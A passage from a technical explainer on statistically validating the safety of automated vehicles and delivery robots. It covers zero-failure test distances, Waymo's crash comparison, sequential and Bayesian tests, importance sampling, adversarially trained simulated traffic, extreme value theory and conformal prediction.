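ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any component failing, applies this formula to automatic emergency braking. Such a system can brake hard for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. In the standard's example, false braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Suppose a country's cars drive 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 of these collisions, or one per 2 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that false braking is no more frequent than this, the test car must drive 6 million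 kilometres without any false braking.

The standard prescribes no confidence level. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, its example uses 67%, which would cut the drive to 2.2 million kilometres. But then a system exactly at the limit passes one time in three. Going from 67% to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.2. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which corresponds to a starting point of 63%.)

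They also examined ten proposals for reducing the driving:

| Proposal | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Allow for harmless failures | Permits more false brakings, since few cause a crash | The calculation leaves out uncertainty about how few |
| Split the failure into steps | Measures each step separately | Figures from older systems may not apply |
| Test redundant sensors separately | Each sensor can have a looser target | Sensors can fail together |
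| Accept less certainty | Shortens the drive directly | Hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient | Badly chosen hypotheses void the guarantee |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts earlier knowledge | No agreed way to express that knowledge |
| Drive risky routes | Produces failures sooner | Nobody has shown how to correct the result for real routes |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Results depend on the chosen measure |
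| Replay old recordings | Reuses kilometres already driven | No validated method for new sensors |
| Test chosen scenarios | Skips uneventful driving | No agreed standard for sufficient coverage |

Allowing for harmless failures can greatly reduce the test distance required. Suppose another car is following closely in one in ten false brakings, and its driver fails to stop in time in one in ten of those cases. Then only 1 false braking in 100 causes a collision, so the permitted rate of false braking is 100 times higher and the required distance falls from 6 million kilometres to 60,000. But both fractions are estimates, and they can change with the system under test. A system that brakes falsely mainly in dense traffic will have a car close behind it far more often.

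Redundancy can help even more when the sensors fail independently. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But if fog causes a tenth of the camera's misses and also blinds the scanner, both miss at least 1 pedestrian in 10,000.

Betschinske and colleagues found no proposal that is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none that could replace road driving entirely. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. But the negative result is more convincing because the study was funded by Continental, a car-parts supplier that would benefit from shorter tests.

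### Rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could measure the failure rates that aviation demands. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that takes as much testing as measuring the combined rate.

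In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an assessor who has no other evidence, and who considers all failure rates equally likely beforehand, should give even odds that a period without failures will be followed by another of the same length. After 300,000 safe crossings, this assessor should put the chance that the next 300,000 will all be safe at about one half.

The same calculation rules out much less extreme targets. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the average German driver's accident rate at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing that a car has a lower rate takes 300,000 hours without an accident, or 34 years of driving day and night.

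Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a car's rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour. Showing that its rate is 20% lower than the human one takes about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, if the test is to have an 80% chance of succeeding when the car really is that much safer.

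Nobody has refuted this arithmetic, but how discouraging it is depends on the size of the fleet and how much better the car is than a human driver. Fleets have turned out to be larger than 100 cars, and the improvement greater than 20%.

### What 271 million miles show

The largest public record comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Waymo's Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for. It compares the crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

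| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

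The counts in the first three rows were calculated from the published percentages and differences. The ranges come from the exact Poisson formula, with the human figure treated as known. This is reasonable as far as random error is concerned, because the human data cover billions of miles.

The reductions are far too large to be due to chance, and they have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison by Kusano and colleagues at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes. The improvement varies by crash type. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now rear-end collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. These include cases in which another driver hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13, which isn't a significant difference.

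Results for a single city can mislead when few crashes would be expected there. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries, and its page lists this as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about two over the same distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time.

The human benchmark is the most debatable part. Human drivers have 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably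 makes the comparison less favorable to its cars.

Another objection is that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly answers this objection. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Analysts also point out that the cars stick to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

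The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because it hasn't driven enough miles for a significant result. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, it could claim at 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The published figures support only a weaker bound of 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, because any of the three crashes in the top row may have been fatal. That count may also grow, since Waymo leaves out a crash until it has the police report.

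Within a few years, Waymo could have driven enough miles to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace its total will reach a billion in under four years. If its death rate is a fifth of the human rate, a billion miles would have a 97% chance of being enough to show that it is lower. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is higher because it was for proving an improvement of only 20%.

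All this evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers. Before a new version carries passengers, Waymo uses other methods to decide whether it is safe enough.

### Stopping when the results look good

Extending a test that has just failed, as developers are often tempted to do, raises the chance of passing above the intended level. Suppose the delivery robot is exactly at its threshold, so it should pass only 5% of the time. The developer plans 300,000 crossings, sees one unsafe crossing, and extends the test to 474,000, the number in the table for one failure. If there is a second, the developer extends the test again to 630,000. Each number is correct for a test planned that way from the start, but with these extensions the robot passes 9.4% of the time, and with unlimited extensions it is certain to pass eventually.

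Restarting the count from zero doesn't help if the robot is unchanged, because each attempt has a 5% chance of passing. After 14 attempts, the robot is more likely than not to have passed at least once.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow the developer to check the results after every crossing. They compare how well two failure rates explain the record. Let r₀ be the threshold, 10⁻⁵, and r₁ a better rate that the developer hopes the robot achieves, say 10⁻⁶. After n crossings with k failures, the ratio of the two likelihoods is approximately

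$$L=\left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)^{k}e^{\,n(r_0-r_1)}$$

Every safe crossing raises L slightly, and every unsafe one divides it by ten. In a one-sided version of the test, the robot passes as soon as L reaches 20. A robot whose failure rate is at or above the threshold has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing, however long the test continues. A robot with no unsafe crossings passes after 333,000 crossings, 11% more than in the fixed test, and each unsafe crossing adds another 256,000 to the number required.

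Betschinske and colleagues consider this freedom to stop at any time the main benefit, rather than a shorter minimum test. They also warn that the guarantee holds only if both rates are at least as strict as the requirement. One published proposal for driver-assistance systems compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one. This shortens the required test drive, but the test no longer keeps the chance of passing an unacceptable system at or below α.

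Waymo also reanalyzes a growing record with each update. The reported reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 92% to December 2025, 94% to March in Waymo (2026)'s update, and 95% to June. Repeated analysis makes no practical difference here, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would be expected to have 58 such crashes, and the probability of it having three or fewer is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

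### Using what the assessor already knows

None of these tests uses anything the developer knew beforehand. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The choice of prior matters a lot when there are few or no failures. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, reaching 95% certainty again takes 300,000 clean crossings. With Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, it takes 192,000. Because only the prior differs between the two cases, Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an agreed method for including earlier knowledge.

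Conservative Bayesian inference, to which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues contributed, avoids choosing a complete prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and then assumes the least favourable prior that is consistent with it. Suppose proofs and component tests justify a probability c that the robot's failure rate is at most p₀, where p₀ is below the threshold. In the worst case, the rate is exactly p₀ with probability c and just above the threshold otherwise. After n safe crossings, the probability that the robot meets its threshold is then at least

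$$\frac{c\,(1-p_0)^n}{c\,(1-p_0)^n+(1-c)(1-\theta)^n}$$

With p₀ = 1 in a million and c = 90%, the robot needs 83,000 failure-free crossings to reach 95% confidence. With c = 70% it needs 233,000. With c = 50% it needs 327,000, which is more than it needs with a flat prior.

The method is especially effective at bounding the chance that the next crossing is unsafe. Before testing, an assessor who is 95% sure that the robot meets its threshold may still have to allow about a 5% chance of this. After 1,000 crossings without a failure, the worst-case chance falls to about 3 in 100,000, because a robot that fails often would almost certainly have failed by then.

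Popov and colleagues think car makers will need some such basis for confidence before they start driving, because the driving alone would take too long. Justifying c is difficult. A developer who sets it at 90% because the previous version did well assumes that the update changed little. The result is also a degree of belief, so it doesn't limit how often the procedure would pass bad robots.

### Crossings that share a street, a day or a software version

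Every formula so far assumes that trials are independent, but they don't have to be equally dangerous. In the simulations by Popov and colleagues, the same probability of overlooking a hazard at high speed causes more serious accidents between junctions than at them. The formulas still hold if the developer draws each trial at random from the real mix of situations, because the bound then applies to the average failure rate.

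This method becomes unreliable when many trials are run under the same conditions. Suppose freezing fog covers the city on 1 day in 1,000, and the robot then fails on 1 crossing in 100 and never at any other time. Its average failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000. If a thousand such robots complete the 300,000 test crossings in six days, the chance that none of those days is foggy is 99.4%, so the robot nearly always passes a test it would fail 95% of the time if its failures were independent. Spreading the test over 3,000 days, at 100 crossings a day, reduces its chance of passing to 15%.

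Streets can have the same effect. If the robot fails once in 100 crossings on 1 street in 1,000, a test on 50 randomly chosen streets has a 95% chance of including none of those streets, however many crossings the robots make.

A cautious assessor can treat each day as one trial. Six days without an unsafe crossing then show only that fewer than 39% of days include one. Even this bound may be too low, because a weather front can last all week, and the days are then not independent trials.

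A thousand robots running the same software version share its faults, but this doesn't invalidate a bound on that version, because those faults are part of the failure rate that the test measures. Pooling trials from several versions does cause a problem, apart from how much each update changes the robot, because the bound then applies only to the versions' average failure rate. If the 300,000 clean crossings consist of 50,000 for each of six versions, they support a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the average of the six. For the newest version alone, the limit is 3 in 50,000, six times the threshold. Waymo also pools its releases, because splitting the miles would make the comparison less precise, so its figures describe the mileage-weighted average of all the versions it has driven.

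## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

In tests on real roads, nearly all of the delivery robot's crossings are uneventful. In a simulator, the developer can choose which crossings to test, which makes failures much easier to find. But the share of simulated crossings that fail then depends on the developer's choices as well as on the robot.

### Why a search gives no rate

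Falsification is the search for a scenario that breaks the rule. An optimiser simulates a crossing, calculates its robustness score, and changes something small, such as standing the van half a metre closer or having the child start a little later. It keeps the changes that lower the score and repeats the process until the score falls below zero. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning instead. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes it as a method that treats the search as a series of decisions and looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

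Both methods are useful for debugging, because a developer can replay a failing scenario and repair its cause. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Suppose the optimiser simulates 100 random crossings, picks the one with the lowest score, in which a child stands behind a van, and then simulates 99,900 variations of it. If the robot never fails, it probably copes well with children behind vans. Only the 100 random runs are evidence about other crossings, and by the rule of three they limit the failure rate to 3 in 100.

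A robot can pass a test that covers every category of scenario and still fail too often in use. Suppose the developer sorts crossings into 1,000 categories by weather, road type and traffic, and simulates one crossing from each. If the robot fails on a tenth of the crossings in ten of the categories and never in the others, it has a 35% chance of completing the test without a failure. If those ten categories make up 1% of real crossings, its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the threshold.

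A long list of failures doesn't give a rate either, since 500 simulated collisions may be 500 versions of something that happens once in a billion crossings. Kim's experiment shows how much the choice of tests matters. In simulation, a Franka Panda robot arm with a conventional scripted controller picked up and placed objects. It failed 67% of the time in 10,000 runs that spread friction, weight and other conditions evenly over their ranges. Kim then ran the same arm and controller 10,000 more times in the conditions where the arm had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time, and it failed 36% of the time. Neither figure is a failure rate for a factory, because that would depend on how heavy and slippery the factory's parts are. The second set of runs did suit Kim's purpose, which was to map where the arm starts to fail.

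Adaptive stress testing comes a little closer to estimating a failure rate because it looks for the most likely failure. But the probability of that failure is only a lower bound on the rate, since there may be many others that are slightly less likely.

### Ten million runs

Plain sampling, in which the simulator draws crossings at random with their real probabilities, does give a rate. If p is the failure rate and n the number of runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

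$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The product np is the expected number of failures, so a standard error of 10% of the estimated rate requires about 100 failures. At 1 failure in 100,000 crossings, that takes 10 million runs. The zero-failure test needs only 300,000 runs because it shows that the rate is below the threshold without measuring it.

A developer who wants a 95% chance of estimating the failure probability p to within 10% of its true value needs about 38 million runs. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, use a more cautious formula, which gives 200 million. They also prove that if the number of runs grows much more slowly than 1/p, plain sampling will almost certainly miss the required accuracy, so a tighter formula would not remove the need for many runs. At ten runs a second,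 even 10 million runs take nearly 12 days, and this developer ships new software every two weeks.

### Importance sampling and its weights

A biased set of tests can still give the right rate if the developer knows how biased it is. Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution Q in which dangerous ones are more common than in the real distribution P, and then corrects for the difference:

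$$p=\sum_x f(x)\,P(x)=\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)=E_Q\big[f(x)\,w(x)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) rewrites the failure rate as an average over scenarios drawn from Q. To estimate it, the developer simulates n scenarios from Q, adds up the weights w of those that fail, and divides by n. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q gives some probability to every scenario in which the robot can fail.

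Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on 1 crossing in 10,000, and the robot fails on 8% of those crossings and never otherwise. Its failure rate is 8 in a million crossings. The developer makes a child run out in half of the simulated crossings and draws the other half at random from ordinary traffic. Crossings with a running child are now about 5,000 times as common as on the street, so each has a weight of 0.0002. The others are half as common, so each has a weight of 2. In 10,000 runs about 400 fail, and the estimate is 400 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or 8 in a million. A standard error of 10% of the estimate takes about 2,400 runs, while plain sampling would need 12.5 million.

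The best possible Q contains only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every run then has weight p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can construct this Q without already knowing all the failures, but the cross-entropy method approaches it in steps. It fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs so far, draws new scenarios from that distribution, and repeats.

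### Splitting a rare event into five stages

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Let F₁ be the tenth of crossings with the lowest robustness scores, F₂ the lowest tenth of those, and so on, until F₅ contains only failures. Then

$$p=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\,P(F_3\mid F_2)\,P(F_4\mid F_3)\,P(F_5\mid F_4)=0.1^5=10^{-5}$$

The simulator runs some crossings and keeps the 10% that come closest to failing. It restarts each one ten times from the moment it passed the first level, with new random behaviour by the pedestrians, and again keeps the closest 10%. Each stage only has to estimate a probability of 0.1. With n runs in a stage, the squared relative error is 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n, and the squared errors over five stages add up to about 45/n. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total, instead of 10 million.

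Subset simulation applies the same idea to scenarios described by a fixed list of numbers, such as the van's position and the child's speed. It makes small random changes to these numbers instead of restarting a crossing halfway. It accepts a change according to how likely the new scenario is in reality, and rejects any change that takes the scenario out of the current level. For failures that develop through a chain of events, He and colleagues suggest subset simulation.

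The figure of 22,500 is optimistic, because restarted crossings share a history and aren't independent. Splitting also needs a score that falls gradually before a failure. If the robot's vision software freezes and the robot drives on, the score can drop from a safe value to a negative one with no close calls in between, and restarting from other close calls won't make a freeze more likely.

### Traffic trained to be dangerous

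Importance sampling gets harder as the number of altered decisions grows. On a highway, every nearby car decides every second whether to brake, accelerate or change lanes, and an episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all these decisions. If changing the odds of one decision raises the average squared weight by 10%, changing 100 of them raises it about 14,000-fold, which makes the estimate useless.

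Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by altering very few decisions. They first simulated ordinary traffic from recordings of people driving on dry Michigan highways in daylight. Each second, every simulated car either changes lanes to the left or right or takes one of 31 accelerations, choosing each of these 33 actions as often as drivers did in similar situations. A reinforcement-learning program then learned how dangerous each action would be to the car under test. It used stand-in models of that car, because testers usually don't know how the real one will react.

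At a critical moment, the program picks the surrounding car that poses the greatest challenge and makes its dangerous actions more likely. All other cars, and all cars at other times, behave as usual, so their ratios are 1. For example, if a real driver in that position would cut in once in 1,000 times and the simulated car does so once in 10, a collision after the cut-in counts as one hundredth of a collision. Altering one car for a few seconds is often enough, because most crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, 91.5% of American motor vehicle crash deaths occurred in crashes of one or two vehicles. Feng and colleagues tested two simulated automated cars this way and report that it reduced the testing needed by several orders of magnitude.

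The accelerations in this traffic range from −4 to 2 metres per second squared, so no car makes an emergency stop. Importance sampling can't correct this omission, because a scenario with zero probability in P has zero weight, however often the simulator runs it.

In 2023 the group let a neural network choose the odds. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, began with a pure search, in which the network controlled the eight nearest cars and received a reward of 20 for each crash it caused. Ordinary reinforcement learning got nowhere. When they discarded the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was near, the network learned to cause crashes. That was still only a way of finding failures, so for estimating the rate they used a different reward:

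$$r(x)=-f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\frac{P(x)}{B(x)}$$

Here f is 1 for a crash, Q is the distribution that the network is learning to produce, and B is the distribution of the episodes used for training. Averaging over those episodes cancels B:

$$\sum_x B(x)\,r(x)=-\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}=-E_Q\big[f(x)\,w(x)^2\big]$$

Apart from its sign, the last expression is the average squared contribution of a run to the estimate. The average contribution is always p, so reducing the average square reduces the variance. The network is therefore rewarded for crashes only when they make the estimate more precise. B has to stay fixed during training. When the researchers instead collected episodes using the network's current behaviour, crashes became more frequent as training went on, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

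The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Feng and colleagues counted how many drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. It took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. Without retraining, the same traffic also made testing a second automated car about a thousand times faster. At a simulated German roundabout, the number of drives fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. The researchers also extended the highway drives to 25 kilometres and put a real Lincoln running open-source driving software on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated cars as though they were on the road with it. Across all the experiments, they report that testing was between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster.

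The trained traffic raised the crash rate on the two-lane highway from 1.58 in 10 million to 3.2 in 1,000, a factor of about 20,000. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100, about a tenth as much, because the crashes had unequal weights in the estimate. Arief and colleagues warn more generally that causing more failures doesn't by itself make an estimate better. The factor of 2,100 also leaves out the runs needed to train the network.

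To check the estimate, the researchers ran 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. At the crash rate they report, those drives contained only 37 crashes, enough to determine the true rate to within roughly a third. The check can therefore rule out an estimate that is half the true rate, but not one that misses a quarter of the crashes. Their separate comparisons for each type of crash use even fewer crashes.

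He and colleagues propose using importance sampling after every software update, so that proof can keep pace with development. The result with the second car suggests that a sampler trained on one version could work on the next, which would save a lot of testing. But an update can introduce a kind of failure that the old sampler never provokes.

### Half the truth, with a small error

Suppose the delivery robot fails on another 8 crossings in a million, when a jogger comes round a blind corner. The true failure rate is now 16 in a million, above the threshold of 10. The developer doesn't know about the jogger failures and repeats the earlier test, with 5,000 runs in which a child runs out and 5,000 ordinary ones.

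About 400 of the runs with a child fail, which again gives 8 in a million, with a standard error of 0.4. The ordinary runs have only a 4% chance of including a failure with a jogger. So in 96 of 100 such tests, the developer reports this estimate, which is half the true rate, and passes a robot that should fail. In the other 4, one failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 208 in a million. The average over all the tests is 0.96 × 8 + 0.04 × 208 = 16 in a million, which is the true rate, so the estimate is unbiased even though it is wrong in nearly every test.

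*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a sampler can look efficient while underestimating the failure rate. In a simple case of the theorem, a quantity follows the standard normal distribution, and failure means a value above 4 or below −4. The sampler draws from a normal distribution centred on 4, so it quickly gives a precise estimate of the probability of a value above 4. A draw below −4 has a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁶, so even a trillion runs would almost certainly contain none, and there would be no sign in the results that half the failures are missing.

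The same error appeared in experiments with two separate failure regions. When the cross-entropy method fitted a single bell curve, it found only one region and its estimated failure rate was about 50% too low, yet it mostly reported a relative error below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but a tester must know how many kinds of failure there are to choose the right number of curves.

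Running several different samplers helps a little. In a car-following test where the true crash rate was unknown, Arief and colleagues assumed the lower estimates were wrong, because a sampler is more likely to miss failures than to report false ones. But if all the samplers miss the same failures, their agreement is not evidence that the estimates are correct.

### Certifying an upper bound

Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They assume that danger never falls as conditions such as pedestrian speed or road slipperiness increase. If the robot is safe when a pedestrian walks at 2 metres per second on a road of a certain slipperiness, it must also be safe with anyone slower on any road with more grip. Each safe run then proves a box of milder scenarios safe. They count every scenario outside the boxes as a failure, even if it is safe,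 so the probability of landing outside them can't be lower than the true failure rate.

The boxes' jagged outline makes sampling inefficient. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe from unsafe scenarios, and tighten its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. An optimiser then finds the most likely scenario in each part of the unsafe region, and the sampler draws from bell curves centred on these scenarios. This stage requires no further simulation, because the network classifies scenarios as safe or unsafe. In the car-following test, the network reduced the number of bell curves from 5,644 to 42. They calculate that checking whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

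The guarantee depends on danger increasing in one direction, and on streets it often doesn't. A jogger may be out of the robot's path before it arrives, while someone walking would still be in it. Arief and colleagues say their own driving test only comes close to meeting this condition. The method also assumes that the random inputs follow a normal distribution, though they expect it to extend to some other distributions. Each box also covers a smaller share of the scenarios as the number of variables grows. If two variables each run evenly from 0 to 1, a safe run at 0.8 on both covers 64% of the scenarios. With the 15 variables of the driving test, a safe run at 0.8 on all of them would cover 3.5%.

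Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain an upper bound without assuming anything about the shape of the failure region. DNV, whose researcher Vegard Flovik co-wrote the paper, sums up the method as find, target and certify. A statistical model called a Gaussian process first learns where failures begin, choosing most of its tests near the boundary. The developer then draws a share a of the runs from the region it identifies and the rest from ordinary operation. This mixture means that no weight can exceed 1/(1 − a), and so, with probability at least 1 − α,

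$$p\ \le\ \bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V̂ is the observed variance of its terms. The last term allows for failures that the test didn't happen to include.

With that term, the bound in the jogger example is about 1,700 in a million instead of 8, after 10,000 runs, half of them ordinary, at 95% confidence. This bound is correct, because it lies above the true rate of 16 in a million, but it is 170 times the threshold of 1 in 100,000. Even if the robot never failed, the bound would take 1.7 million runs to fall to that threshold, nearly six times as many as the plain zero-failure test needs.

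A sharper formula would help only up to a point, because a kind of failure that nobody has thought of turns up only in the ordinary runs. Ruling it out at a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 ordinary runs, however many targeted runs the developer adds. Importance sampling can cut the runs needed to measure a known danger by a factor of thousands, but it can't reduce the number needed to rule out an unknown one unless something else, such as a proof, shows that ordinary crossings are safe. Feng and colleagues checked for unknown dangers in one simulated car with 234 million ordinary drives, but a developer who could run that many for every version wouldn't need the faster test.

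Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on failures that were much more common. In one test, a simulated car had to brake behind another. The starting distances and speeds were safe for a car that could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but this one braked at only 3, and 0.845% of starts ended in a collision. The new bound approached that figure faster than the standard binomial bound did. In the other test, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights, and it failed in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound was 1.43%, a small improvement.

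### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory extrapolates from the closest calls in ordinary operation, so it needs neither a simulator nor a search. The version that He and colleagues describe uses post-encroachment time to measure how close each call was, with a value below zero representing a crash.

The developer could group the robot's crossings into blocks of 1,000 and record the shortest time in each block. Let z be that time with a minus sign, so that the closest call has the largest value. If the largest of many independent values from one distribution, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable pattern as the blocks grow, the pattern must be a generalised extreme value distribution:

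$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-m}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

G(z) is the probability that a block contains nothing worse than z. m is the typical closest call in a block, σ is how much the closest call varies between blocks, and ξ is how slowly the probability of more extreme values falls. The probability of at least one crash in a block is 1 − G(0).

Suppose the closest call in a typical block is 1 second and the spread σ is 0.15 seconds. The predicted crash rate then depends almost entirely on ξ:

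| ξ | Predicted crashes per million crossings |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 14 |

With 50 blocks, or 50,000 crossings, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If the best estimate of ξ is 0, all five rows are plausible, and they range from a robot that can never crash to one that fails to meet its threshold.

More data would narrow the range, but only if the assumptions hold. The developer can test some of them. Blocks of 500 and of 2,000 crossings should give about the same estimated crash rate, and a curve fitted to summer crossings should predict how often gaps of less than 0.7 seconds occur in winter. These checks may reveal a problem if crossings at dusk and in daylight follow different distributions. He and colleagues concede that in most practical cases the assumptions may not hold, and that fitting the curve adds its own errors.

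No such check can show that crashes lie on the same curve as near misses. A robot might always pass at least 1 second behind any pedestrian it sees. Its closest calls would then bunch just above 1 second, the fitted ξ would be well below zero, and the formula would predict that a crash is impossible. But the robot might also fail to see a pedestrian on 1 crossing in 50,000 and drive into them, with no near misses beforehand. A record of 50,000 crossings has a 37% chance of containing no such collision, in which case the developer would predict a crash rate of zero for a robot that fails at twice the accepted rate.

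## Conformal prediction, scenario optimisation and PAC-Bayes bounds

Extreme value theory gives a wrong crash rate if near misses don't follow the assumed curve. Conformal prediction, scenario optimisation and PAC-Bayes bounds are distribution-free, meaning they hold whatever the shape of the data's distribution. They still assume that the data come from the same distribution as the situations the robot will meet.

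### An error radius around each pedestrian

To plan a crossing, a robot has to predict where people will be in the next few seconds, usually with a neural network that nobody can verify. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns the network's past errors into a safety margin. The developer records k pedestrians who played no part in training the network and measures how far each one ended up from the predicted position. With the errors R sorted from smallest to largest, the margin is

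$$C=R_{(p)},\qquad p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where δ is the accepted probability of a larger error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and δ = 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the next pedestrian will be within 0.8 metres of the predicted position with a probability of at least 95%.

The proof assumes that the 99 recorded pedestrians and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 in 100 chance of being among the 95 smallest. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so a bad predictor also gets a correct radius, but a larger one.

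In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built such radii into a planner. If the delivery robot must stay 0.5 metres from people and the radius is 0.8 metres, the planner keeps it 1.3 metres from each predicted position. As long as the prediction error is within the radius, the real distance is at least 0.5 metres. Because a prediction can fail at any time step, Lindemann and colleagues divided δ by the number of steps. With 30 steps and an overall δ of 5%, the error at each step may exceed the radius at most 1 time in 600.

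Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner in the CARLA simulator on a car at a junction with four pedestrians, using 1,500 recordings to set the radii. The car broke the distance rule in 1 of 100 runs, within the theorem's limit of 5%. However, the theorem did not strictly apply to this car, because they had used the smallest of several radii for each prediction time and had let the planner relax the distance constraint to allow for a slight mismatch between their equations and the simulated car. They also checked the radii alone in a simpler simulation, where the pedestrians stayed inside them in 498 of 500 test recordings. This rate of 99.6% is well above the guaranteed 95%, mainly because dividing δ between the steps is a cautious way to combine them.

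### 99,999 recordings

The delivery robot needs a much smaller δ. If the radius may fail on only 1 crossing in 100,000, the rule requires

$$(k+1)(1-\delta)\le k\quad\Rightarrow\quad k\ \ge\ \frac1\delta-1=99{,}999$$

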